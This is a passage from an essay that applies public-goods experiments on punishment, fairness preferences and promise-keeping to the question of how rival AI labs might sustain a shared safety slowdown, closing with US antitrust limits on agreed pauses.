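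Fehr and Gächter ran another experiment in 2002, in which one token spent on punishment always removed three from the person punished. Macmillan's textbook figure *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, based on their data, shows the same pattern of contributions rising with punishment and falling without it. Many later experiments have used the one-to-three ratio.

### How large the fine has to be

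At that rate, a fine of 12 units cancels a lone free rider's gain and costs its rivals 4 units to impose. If the rivals never misjudge a lab, a slightly larger fine deters every selfish lab that believes it will be imposed, and nobody ever has to pay.

Now suppose the labs misjudge 20% of cases either way, so that they miss one free rider in five and fine one careful lab in five. A fine of *F* then costs a free rider 0.8*F* on average, but it also costs a careful lab 0.2*F*. Free riding is unprofitable only if

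0.8*F* − 0.2*F* ≥ 12

which means a fine of at least 20. Even when all four labs are careful, each loses 4 units a round on average to undeserved fines and spends another 1.3 on fining the others.

| Cases misjudged | Fine needed | Each careful lab earns |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12 | 32 |
| 10% | 15 | 30 |
| 20% | 20 | 26.7 |
| 30% | 30 | 20 |

If the labs misjudge 30% of cases, they are no better off than if none had contributed, although people outside the labs still benefit from the safety effort. At 50%, no fine works, because careful labs pay it as often as free riders do.

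The calculation assumes that a careful lab stays careful after its rivals have fined it by mistake. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) found that people often stop contributing after being punished by mistake. Participants played 50 rounds in groups of three, contributing all or none of their 20 tokens each round. In some groups, the public record showed 10% of contributions as "no contribution". The table gives average earnings per round.

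| What one token could remove | Accurate records | Faulty records |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no punishment) | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Three tokens | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Six tokens | 25.5 | 23.5 |

With faulty records, the one-to-three tool more than doubled contributions, from 4.0 tokens to 9.6, but earnings fell. The abstract reports this fall as significant, but in a direct comparison of the groups, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.319). It seems clear that punishment didn't raise earnings, even though the error rate was low and the game was long. People who were punished despite having contributed were less likely to contribute in the next round. The harsher tool raised contributions to 16.0 tokens, but earnings were still about the same as without punishment.

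### Punishing people who cooperate

Some people punish cooperators on purpose. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the four-lab game for ten rounds with punishment at one to three, and for ten without. These are the average contributions in seven of the cities:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
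| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in eleven of the cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Students in all the cities punished free riders to a fairly similar degree. The cities differed much more in how heavily students punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Contributions were lower in cities where students did this more.

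Revenge explains some of the punishment of cooperators. Students who were punished in one round tended to punish cooperators more in the next, perhaps because they guessed that cooperators had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people want to do better than others. That motive worries me more among AI labs.

A lab that spends one unit to take three from a rival gains two units relative to that rival, even if the rival has been careful. The students in the games earned nothing extra for finishing first, but labs compete for customers and investors. They therefore have a commercial reason to weaken even their most careful competitor and to describe this as safety enforcement.

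Students punished cooperators less in countries where people trust the law and disapprove strongly of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues infer that informal punishment works best alongside effective formal law and shouldn't replace it. The Boston result is mildly encouraging for American labs, and the Chengdu result gives no reason to think punishment would fail with Chinese ones. But students' attitudes to fare dodging are weak evidence of whether rival companies accept a common standard for testing models.

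### Long games and retaliation

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave everyone poorer, because nobody receives the money that the punisher pays or the target loses. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups with fixed members earned less with punishment than without it at first, but earned more from the fourth round on. Groups whose members changed every round earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds.

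Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested whether punishment would raise earnings in a longer game. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes how they had 207 people play for either ten or fifty rounds in fixed groups of three. In the ten-round games, people who could punish contributed 3.6 tokens more than people who couldn't, but earned 4.7 tokens a round less. In the fifty-round games, they contributed 9.6 tokens more and earned about 3 tokens a round more. People who knew the game would be long also gave more and punished less harshly from the beginning. In the fiftieth round, earnings collapsed as players free rode or punished without fear of the consequences.

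If each round is one generation of models, the labs' game may last closer to ten rounds than fifty. Häggström's example allowed for only six more generations. Labs could learn faster by checking each other's conduct every month instead of at every release.

These experiments also protected punishers, since their targets couldn't tell who had punished them. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a third stage in which people learned who had punished them and could retaliate. In groups that changed every round, targets retaliated against a quarter of all punishments. Averaged over the three sessions, contributions were 3.6 tokens without punishment and 5.0 with it. (The paper prints an average of 3.8, which doesn't match its own session figures.) But by the last round, contributions with punishment had fallen to 3.1 tokens, compared with 9.3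 in a control session where nobody could retaliate. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), concludes that cooperators become less willing to punish when free riders can retaliate, and that groups end up earning less than they would without any punishment.

A longer game doesn't obviously solve this. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, ran 30 rounds of the four-lab game. One set of groups couldn't punish, another could punish once per round anonymously, and a third could keep punishing and retaliating as long as they wanted. In the second half, average earnings were 22.7, 27.7 and 24.3 tokens respectively. The two sets that could punish contributed similar amounts, but where people could retaliate, some got into feuds and spending on punishment never declined. With only ten groups of each kind,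 the difference between 27.7 and 24.3 could be chance. Still, only the groups that could punish without facing retaliation earned significantly more than those that couldn't punish.

Andrighetto et al. are more optimistic. In their experiment, players kept the same identities throughout, and cooperation was no lower than in earlier experiments without retaliation. Whether players could communicate mattered more. Lab leaders can talk to each other within the limits of competition law, so a feud isn't inevitable. But a lab can hardly attack a rival publicly without being identified.

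### Does anyone punish like this outside experiments?

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012) that these experiments show how people use a means of punishment that an experimenter gives them, but not whether they punish this way elsewhere. In anthropologists' accounts of small societies, people rarely make large personal sacrifices to punish a free rider. They gossip about the offender, ridicule them or avoid them, and they decide on harsher penalties as a group so that no single person has to bear the burden or face revenge alone.

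One reply, from Gächter, is that punishment should be rare wherever it works, because the threat is enough. The experiments lend this some support. In Engelmann and Nikiforakis's groups without retaliation, people punished much less in the second half of the game while contributing more. But punishment can also be rare because nobody dares to use it, and we can tell the two cases apart by checking whether people are free riding. Nikiforakis gives the example of governments that were reluctant to punish countries for refusing to sign the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Those countries were plainly free riding, so the lack of punishment didn't show that the threat was working.

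Other replies point to cases where people do punish. Fehr and Gächter cite the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities boycotted shops and expelled strikebreakers from football teams and choirs. A field experiment by Loukas Balafoutas and Nikiforakis also found that people punished strangers who broke everyday norms, but many held back for fear of retaliation. The miners' case arguably supports Guala as much as his critics, since whole communities acted together and each member gave up little. For labs, this suggests that joint measures are more realistic than one company punishing a careless rival alone.

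### What labs could do to each other

In the experiments, a player can spend one unit to remove three from another player. Labs have no equivalent tool, but they can hurt each other in several ways. To work like the experimental tool, a sanction has to harm the target more than the punisher, affect only the offender, and be recognisable as a response to cutting corners.

Public criticism takes little effort and is easy to direct at a particular lab. It doesn't take anything from the rival directly, so its effect depends on whether customers, recruits or politicians care. Herrmann and colleagues mention evidence that disapproval can lead people to give more, even when it costs them no money. But outsiders may discount criticism from a competitor, and the target can respond with accusations of its own. Public criticism is more like the gossip Guala describes than the punishment used in experiments.

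Labs could also stop sharing information with an offender, such as warnings about attacks or the results of safety tests. This withdraws cooperation from the offender alone, but the other labs lose the information it would have supplied in return. It can also backfire badly, because a careless lab that no longer hears about a new type of attack becomes more dangerous to everyone. Labs would do better to withhold something commercially valuable, such as joint purchasing of computing power, though competition law might stop them. They also can't exclude anyone from information they publish, such as the loss curves published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

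Hiring away a rival's staff comes closest to the experimental tool, since the hiring lab pays a premium and the rival loses someone who may be hard to replace. But labs recruit from careful and careless rivals alike, so the rival may not see it as punishment, and it has no reason to improve its conduct if the recruiting will continue anyway. A careless lab that loses its best safety researchers will also probably become more careless. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, which at least makes the reason clear.

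Lobbying for stricter rules costs money and may eventually hurt an offender badly, but a general rule also binds the lab that lobbied for it. Critics can call the lobbying an attempt at regulatory capture, as Sacks did in September. If the lobbying succeeds, the government does the punishing, so it is better understood as a request for an outside authority.

Nobody knows what any of these measures would cost. The cost matters because people's use of punishment depends strongly on how much damage each unit spent does to the target, a finding by Martijn Egas and Arno Riedl that *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* cites. If each unit spent took only one unit from the target, deterring a lone free rider would cost its rivals 12 units per offence instead of 4.

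### Rivals or a chosen authority

A lab that punishes a rival also falls behind the labs that stand by. Han and colleagues' race model includes only part of this problem, because it has two companies and so no bystanders. When a company punishes a rival for breaking a safety promise, it slows both the rival and itself. With four labs, one that gives up 4 units to punish the offender also loses 4 units relative to each of the two bystanders, so each of the three has a strong incentive to leave the punishing to another. An institution outside the race can slow the offender without slowing anyone else.

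In Han and colleagues' model, punishing all risky work suppresses fast development even where the risk is low enough for speed to benefit society. Early in a technology's life, nobody can estimate the risk well enough to exempt those cases. Han and colleagues therefore have companies punish only those that broke a promise to be safe. Outsiders may also find a broken promise easier to recognise than an unsafe AI model, provided the promise was specific.

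People seem willing to join a system of sanctions once they have seen it work. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) had 84 people choose in each of 30 rounds between a community whose members could punish and reward each other and one where they couldn't. About a third chose the community with sanctions at first, but by the end more than nine in ten had joined it, and its members were contributing nearly everything they had. The members did the punishing themselves, so the experiment supports agreeing to sanctions in advance more than it supports delegating them.

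Arne Traulsen and colleagues came closer to testing delegation. They let people choose between punishing free riders themselves and paying beforehand into a common pool that did it for them. *The probabilistic pool punishment* recounts that most chose the pool if it also punished people who hadn't paid into it. An authority funded by the labs would likewise need to penalise labs that refused to pay their share, because otherwise each would hope that the others would keep it running.

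An authority costs money even when every lab behaves well, whereas rivals spend nothing unless they have to carry out their threats. The authority justifies this cost by making fewer mistakes. Suppose rivals misjudge 20% of cases and an authority with embedded evaluators misjudges 5%. The fine needed then falls from 20 units to 13.3, and each careful lab earns 31.1 units before paying for the authority, compared with 26.7 when rivals do the judging. The labs would therefore be better off with the authority if it cost each lab less than about 4.4 units a round. An authority could also make retaliation less likely, since the offender would have no particular rival to blame.

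METR could judge whether a lab had broken its promise, but it could not fine the lab, and the lab can withdraw METR's access. One remedy would be for each lab to pay a deposit in advance, which it would lose if the authority found that it had broken its promise. Nobody would then have to decide after a breach whether punishing the lab was worth the trouble. A deposit of 20 units would cover the fine even at the higher error rate, although a lab about to win the race might be willing to lose it.

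A voluntary authority would find it harder to attract members than the community in Gürerk's experiment did. People who stayed outside that community got nothing from its contributions, so they could see that they were earning less than members and had a reason to join. A lab that stays outside the authority still benefits from the members' safety effort and doesn't have to help pay for the authority. The authority holds no deposit from that lab and no promise it could enforce, so the members would have to punish the lab themselves or persuade a government to make membership compulsory.

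## Fairness norms and the division of the burden

A lab may stay out of a safety agreement because it wants to free-ride, or because it thinks the terms are unfair. In experiments, people regularly turn down money when somebody else would get much more of it, so concern for fairness can stop labs from reaching an agreement. Many people also pass up chances to cheat those who have treated them well, so the same concern can help an agreement last.

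### Unequal outcomes and unkind intentions

Economists model fairness in two main ways. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that people compare their own payoff with everyone else's. If *n* players earn *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, player *i*'s satisfaction is

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

The first term is the player's own payoff. The second adds up how far each better-off player is ahead, divides by the number of other players, and multiplies by α, the player's dislike of being behind. The third does the same for how far the player is ahead of each worse-off player, with β as the player's dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and is never larger than α, because people usually mind being behind more than being ahead. Someone with a β of 0.5 doesn't care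 whether they keep a dollar or give it to one other person who has less. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead, but leave such people out of the model.

*Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) models people who give up some of their own payoff to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind. They judge kindness by the other person's intentions, which they infer from what that person could have done instead and what that person expected them to do. In a prisoner's dilemma with small stakes, mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, because each player sees the other making a sacrifice. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because each sees the other refusing to make one.

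The two models predict different reactions to a law that makes every lab wait 60 days. Labs that only dislike unequal outcomes would be content with it, since everyone waits. In Rabin's model, a rival earns no goodwill by doing what the law requires, so its wait gives the other labs no reason to do anything extra.

Fehr and Schmidt's model and Rabin's also treat stakes differently. In Fehr and Schmidt's, multiplying all the payoffs by a million doesn't change what people choose. In Rabin's, fairness matters less as the stakes grow, until only material interest is left. Rabin thinks most people would reject 10 cents out of a dollar but accept $1 million out of $10 million. If he is right, goodwill won't do much to sustain cooperation between labs worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

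People seem to care both about unequal outcomes and about the intentions behind them. Fehr and Schmidt describe a 1995 experiment by Blount in which a random device made some offers and a person made the others. Some people turned down unequal offers even from the device, but they demanded more when a person had chosen the offer. Other experiments, however, found no sign that intentions mattered. Katuščák and Miklánek studied why people match others' contributions in public goods games, and found that returning kindness explained almost none of it.

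### One selfish lab among four

A lab that free rides on three generous rivals earns 44 units while they earn 24. It is 20 units ahead of each of them, so under Fehr and Schmidt's formula its satisfaction is 44 − 20β. If it contributes like the others, all four earn 32 and nobody is ahead. Contributing is at least as good when

32 ≥ 44 − 20β

which means β ≥ 0.6. If a lab's β is lower than that, giving nothing is its dominant strategy.

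Suppose one lab cares only about its own payoff and gives nothing, while the other three care a lot about fairness and give equal amounts. If one of the three cuts its contribution by a unit, it saves 0.6. It also catches up with the free rider by one unit, but moves one unit ahead of each of the other two contributors. Because it minds being behind at least as much as being ahead, catching up with the free rider makes up for moving ahead of one contributor. Moving ahead of the other lowers its utility by β/3, which is less than a third of a unit and so less than the 0.6 it saves. It therefore gains by cutting, however much it cares about fairness. The other two are in the same position, and contributions fall to zero.

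Fehr and Schmidt prove this for any number of players, *n*. The only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute if the number of players who would never contribute, divided by *n* − 1, is more than half the return each player gets from a contributed unit. In the four-lab game, one such lab makes this ratio 1/3, which is more than half the return (0.2), so no lab contributes. If each unit returned 0.8 to every lab, three labs with α and β both at 0.8 could keep contributing without the fourth. If their α rose to 1.2, they would resent the free rider too much to continue.

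Fehr and Schmidt estimate from bargaining experiments that 40% of people have a β of about 0.6 and the rest have less. Four randomly chosen people would all reach 0.6 only 2.6% of the time. That figure is probably too pessimistic, since fewer than a third of the students in Zurich were free riders according to their own tables. Still, 73% of the players in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed gave nothing in the last round. Even four labs with a high enough β could all contribute nothing, because none of them wants to contribute alone.

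If players can punish free riders, a dislike of being behind can help sustain cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that about 61% of random groups of four could then sustain full cooperation, assuming that each unit spent on punishment takes five from the target. One person with a strong enough dislike of being behind can be enough. At the rate of one to three that many experiments use, one person is no longer enough. In a group of four labs, a lab that spends one unit on punishment gains two on the free rider but falls one behind each of the two bystanders. It is then one unit poorer and, on average, as far behind as before, so it has a reason to punish only if others join in.

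### Turning down a good deal

The bargaining experiments mostly use the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing.

Real proposers are much more generous. In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the money, and under 4% were below 20%. Responders often rejected low offers. The pattern was similar in Indonesia when the sum was worth three months' income. This is some evidence against Rabin's guess about stakes, though an AI lab has far more at stake than three months' income.

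In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), where α measures how much it dislikes getting less than the other player. If α is 1, the threshold is a third. Suppose two labs can sign a deal that raises one from 20 units to 25 and the other from 20 to 21. The second lab would get only a sixth of the total gain. If its α is 1, its dislike of being four units behind outweighs the one unit it gains, so it refuses, and both labs stay at 20.

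This is a serious problem for an agreement that leaves out a reluctant lab. Three labs that each give 20 units without the fourth earn 24 each, which is better than the 20 they would earn if nobody contributed. But each would also be 20 units behind the outsider, which lowers its satisfaction to 24 − 6.7α. A lab with an α above 0.6 would therefore prefer no agreement. By Fehr and Schmidt's estimates, 40% of people are above that level, so three randomly chosen people would all accept only about 22% of the time. An enforceable contract wouldn't help, because labs that prefer no agreement wouldn't want to sign it.

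Competition can make fairness irrelevant. Fehr and Schmidt discuss a market game in which nine people compete to make a deal with a tenth. In each of four countries, the nine had bid away all the gains within about six rounds. None of them could prevent an unequal result, so even a fair-minded bidder had reason to try to come out ahead. A lab that is sure somebody will win the AI race by cutting corners might race for the lead for the same reason.

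### When players start out unequal

The four-lab game gives every lab the same resources, but real labs' resources differ a lot. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) studied the effect of unequal resources in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*. In groups of six, 240 students in Magdeburg played the ten-round climate game from Milinski's experiments. If a group missed the €120 target, its members had a 50% chance of losing their remaining money.

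A computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In some groups, each player put in €2 a round. In others, three players put in €4 a round and three put in nothing, which left the first three with €28 each and the others with €40. The players made their own choices from the fourth round on, and in half the groups they could also announce, on two occasions, how much they planned to give.

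| | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 |
| Equal, with announcements | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal, with announcements | 6 of 10 |

With so few groups, the difference between five and two could be due to chance, but other experiments had similar results. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* reports that groups with unequal endowments were significantly less successful because they gave too much or too little in the early rounds. *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, an overview, finds that inequality tends to reduce cooperation and that the rich often give a smaller share of what they have.

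Dividing the remaining burden equally would have been a bad deal for the poorer players. If everyone had given €2 a round from then on, a poor player would have finished with €14, the same amount they could expect if everyone stopped giving and took the risk. A rich player would have finished with €26 instead of an expected €20.

In the groups that succeeded, the rich usually made up the difference, and rich and poor players each gave about €20 over the whole game. In the groups that failed, the rich gave about €13 each and the poor €18. The groups often diverged early. In the fourth round, rich players gave €3.17 in successful groups, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that the poor won't compensate for the inaction of the rich. This suggests that the AI labs with the most money and computing power should move first and do more than an equal share.

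### What counts as an equal speed limit

Labs could share the burden equally in at least three ways. Under equal limits, each lab does the same thing, such as waiting 60 days. A common speed limit is an example, and it sounds fair because it applies to everyone. Under equal sacrifice, each lab gives up the same proportion of what it has. Under an equal final position, the labs that are ahead give up more until all the labs are level.

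Suppose a leading lab has 30 units, two labs in the middle have 20 each and a lagging lab has 10. They agree to give 40 units of safety effort in total, which returns 16 units to each lab.

| Rule | Leader gives, ends with | Each middle lab gives, ends with | Laggard gives, ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0, 30 | 0, 20 | 0, 10 |
| Equal limits | 10, 36 | 10, 26 | 10, 16 |
| Equal sacrifice | 15, 31 | 10, 26 | 5, 21 |
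| Equal final position | 20, 26 | 10, 26 | 0, 26 |

All three rules produce the same amount of safety and the same result for the labs in the middle. The leader prefers equal limits, while the laggard prefers an equal final position. A selfish leader would refuse an equal final position because it would leave the leader 4 units worse off than no agreement.

The prospects for agreement are fairly good in Fehr and Schmidt's model. Equal limits raise every lab's payoff by 6 and leave the gaps between labs unchanged, so even a laggard that strongly dislikes being behind gains by accepting. A leader would accept an equal final position if β, its aversion to being ahead, is at least 0.3, because closing the gap then makes up for the units it loses.

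Agreement is harder when labs judge each other's intentions. Suppose the leader proposes equal limits, which leave the laggard with 16 units, when the laggard knows another rule would have left it with 26. Rabin measures kindness from the midpoint between the best and worst results that one player could efficiently give the other. Here the midpoint is 21, so the offer of 16 counts as unkind, and if the stakes are low enough the laggard will give up 6 units to stop the leader from gaining 6. Equal sacrifice gives the laggard 21. It is the natural compromise in this example because no lab loses by it and the gaps between labs shrink.

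Equal sacrifice would be very hard to apply to real labs, though, because nobody can measure what the 60 days cost each company, even if the days themselves are easy to count. The leader may be right that it gives up more revenue, and the laggard may also be right that it could run out of money before it catches up.

The two main kinds of speed limit favour different labs. A waiting period roughly preserves the labs' order, as equal limits do. A capability threshold stops the leader first and lets the others continue until they reach it, so the labs end up closer to equal. An agreement that used both might therefore be easier to accept than one that used either alone.

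The best evidence that an equal rule can work among unequal players comes from Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, where a binding common minimum did much better than the other kinds of agreement when players had different endowments. But Fehr and Schmidt predict that cooperation becomes impossible once players differ enough in how much they benefit, even if they can punish each other. Fairness concerns therefore probably wouldn't undermine a common speed limit among similarly advanced labs, but a lab that is far behind is likely to see the limit as a way of keeping it there.

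### Choosing the fairness rule that suits you

People tend to think a rule is fairer when it favours them. After Tavoni and colleagues' climate game, 90% of the poor players agreed that the rich should contribute more, but only 62% of the rich players did.

*On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009) gives an example of how two people can reasonably disagree about what is fair. One has $10, the other has nothing, and they must divide another $30. The first can argue for $15 each, because that divides the new money equally. The second can argue for taking $20 and leaving $10 for the first, because both then end up with $20.

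Climate negotiators have argued about several such rules. Equal emissions per person would suit developing countries best and be extremely expensive for the United States, while equal percentage cuts would be cheapest for Russia. Lange and colleagues calculated what each rule would cost four major parties, then asked people involved in climate policy which rules those parties supported. The answers generally matched the parties' interests. *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the survey went to 1,695 people and got 230 replies. The survey measured respondents' perceptions of the parties' positions, so some of the match could reflect the respondents' cynicism.

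The respondents were less cynical about the European Union. They thought it had chosen its rules partly out of fairness and to help the negotiations along, even though those rules also suited it. The EU appeared to support exempting poor countries, which would have cost it something but the United States and Russia much more. A lab can do this too, by backing a safety rule that is expensive for itself and even more expensive for its rivals.

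Differences in how much negotiators care about fairness don't seem to explain their disagreements. Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt, in *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations?*, measured α and β for 116 people who had taken part in climate policy, and found little difference between regions. The published version, *Do Equity Preferences Matter for Climate Negotiators?* (2010), attributes regional differences over climate change more to national interests than to different views of equity. If lab leaders are similar, hiring negotiators who care more about fairness won't settle the argument over who should slow down.

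A leading lab may also get its way without persuading anyone. In *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues had groups choose which of several shared projects to fund, and the groups tended to settle on the one their richest member preferred. Labs could avoid some of this influence by agreeing on a rule before they know whom it will favour. The lead in AI changes often enough that a company might accept a limit on models two generations away, because it can't be sure it will be ahead by then.

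### Restraint or self-dealing?

People can disagree about whether an act is generous or selfish. Amodei's main rivals endorsed his September essay, while Sacks raised the suspicion that it was a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop", as Berkowitz reports.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally. People who already think of Amodei as the good AI executive will find it responsible, and people who think he is a huckster will find "more hucksterdom". Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but that his commercial ambitions come first. Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and Karpf thinks all of its proposals benefit the company. For example, the government would make rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

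Suppose a lab gives 20 units alone, which leaves it with 8 and each rival with 28 instead of 20. If the rivals think the lab has accepted this loss, the act is kind in Rabin's model, and they will give something back if they don't lose too much by doing so. But suppose they think the lab expects another 15 units from a better reputation. It would then end up with 23, more than if it had given nothing. Rabin doesn't count an act as kind if it is also the best choice for the person doing it, so the rivals have no kindness to return and contribute nothing. If they think the lab's real aim is to burden them with rules, the act is hostile, and they may accept a loss to make the plan fail.

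In Fehr and Schmidt's model, rivals care only about who ends up ahead, not why the lab gave the 20 units. Suspicion would still make them less cooperative if it led them to expect Anthropic to come out ahead.

More evidence won't necessarily make people agree about a company's motives. Suppose a company that sincerely wants restraint is twice as likely as a self-dealing one to delay a training run by six weeks. After such a delay, someone who was 80% sure that the company was sincere becomes 89% sure, while someone who was 20% sure rises only to 33%. In Lange and colleagues' survey, people also credited better motives to regions that supported the fairness rule they preferred. A rival that wants a capability threshold might therefore be more suspicious of a lab that asks for a waiting period.

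A sacrifice is more convincing if a self-interested company would find it hard to make. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. OpenAI looked more restrained by that standard, since Altman said in September that it would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do. But companies postpone share offerings for many reasons, so a rival that distrusts Altman could easily find another explanation.

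## Promises, talk and antitrust law

Labs that distrust each other's motives could try talking. Four chief executives could meet, promise to slow down, ask each other difficult questions and agree in advance on what would count as breaking the promise.

According to standard game theory, promises should make little difference if nobody can enforce them. Giving nothing is the dominant strategy in a single round of the four-lab game, so a selfish lab gives nothing whatever its rivals promise. It still wants them to believe its own promise, because it gains if they contribute. Honest and dishonest labs would therefore make the same promise, and nobody would learn anything from it. Economists call this cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and isn't bound by it.

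In theory, talk matters more when the game repeats, because it might help patient labs settle on the equilibrium in which they all contribute.

### What happens when people can talk

People cooperate far more after talking than standard game theory predicts, even in games they play only once. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that discussion raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet's meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the typical person in a group that talked cooperates more than about 84% of people in groups that didn't.

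The kind of talk matters a lot. Balliet found an effect of 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. Written messages may work better when people can write freely. Olivier Bochet, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman (2006) let some groups of four talk in person, others type freely in an anonymous chat room, and others send only numbers showing what they might contribute. The chat room worked almost as well as meeting in person, while sending numbers made no overall difference. People who can write freely can propose a plan, ask whether anyone objects and complain about someone who broke the last plan. A lab that publishes only the number of days it intends to wait is closer to the groups that could send only numbers.

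### Keeping one's word and trusting others more

Talk could increase cooperation because people dislike breaking promises. It could also correct their beliefs about what others will do. A conditional cooperator who hears three others promise to contribute expects more from them, and so gives more, even without feeling bound by any promise.

In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg found signs that messages change both the receiver's beliefs and the sender's behavior. One player decided whether to trust a second, who could then reward the trust or exploit it. When the second player could first send a message in their own words, the share of first players who trusted rose from 56% to 74%. The first players had promised nothing, so their beliefs must have changed. The share of second players willing to reward trust rose from 44% to 67%. The first player had no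 further move, so greater optimism about their partner can't easily explain the change in second players' choices.

People may keep promises because they care about their word, or because they dislike disappointing someone who now expects more. Christoph Vanberg (2008) separated these motives in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* Pairs exchanged messages, and then Vanberg gave half of the deciding players a new partner without telling the partners. The new partner might have received a promise from somebody else and expected just as much. Deciders who had made a promise chose the generous option about 73% of the time when they still faced the person they had promised, but only about 54% of the time when they didn't. Expectations were similar in both cases, so people seem to care about their own word. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer later showed that expectations also matter. People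 who had made a promise kept it more often when they thought the other person was counting on it.

In the four-lab game, a difference of this size could determine whether a lab contributes. At δ = 0.8, a lab needs 63% confidence in each rival, so it would hold back at 54% and contribute at 73%. But 73% would still be too low at δ = 0.6. And if each lab had a 73% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all four did so would be only 28%.

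Vanberg's result is less encouraging for promises made by companies. A lab's new chief executive inherits a predecessor's promises and may feel no more bound by them than Vanberg's deciders felt by other people's promises. Boards and investors can also overrule an executive who wants to keep a promise.

### How long a pledge lasts

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner compared one conversation with many in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). Groups of eight shared a resource that paid less if they overused it. In the version with the stronger temptation to overuse it, groups that couldn't talk earned about a fifth of the maximum possible. Groups that talked once earned a little over half, and those that talked before every round earned nearly three quarters. Groups that talked once and also chose to fine offenders earned the most, about nine tenths after paying for the fines.

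A single conversation therefore has a lasting effect, but people do better if they can keep talking, especially when they can't see clearly what others have done. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (2024), Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler studied repeated games in which players sometimes saw only an unreliable signal of their partner's move. Talking raised earnings whether or not the signals were reliable, but with unreliable signals, cooperation stayed stable only if players could talk before every round. The conversations also made players more lenient and forgiving. Labs see each other's safety work through redacted reports and press releases, so they are much closer to the unreliable case. They would need to ask a rival why it skipped a test before deciding that it had cheated.

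Researchers have less direct evidence on what signing a pledge in public adds. John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes (1988) found that promises made during group discussion predicted cooperation only in groups where every member had promised. A joint signing shows whether everyone has promised. It also lets outsiders hold the signatories to their word, which is impossible in an anonymous experiment. But Charness and Dufwenberg found in *Bare Promises* (2010) that a promise written in advance by the experimenters helped little in a game where people's own words had worked well. Signing the one-page White House Accord may have been more like sending the prepared message.

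The voluntary pledge works fairly well when decision makers hold wrong beliefs, especially if everyone signs. When they make errors, it works only if the labs keep talking. In both cases it depends on people who mind breaking their word. A public pledge without further discussion would probably help somewhat at first, but less with each new generation of models.

### What American law forbids

US antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to in these conversations. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", without asking why the companies made them. These usually include agreements to fix prices or limit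 output.

Labs could cooperate on safety without limiting output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, reporting incidents to each other, pooling computing power for safety work and setting technical standards, as well as pauses. Sharing commercially sensitive information can still cause legal trouble, but a pause carries the greatest risk. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that competitors who pause together are agreeing not to develop or sell products for a while, which looks like a textbook limit on output.

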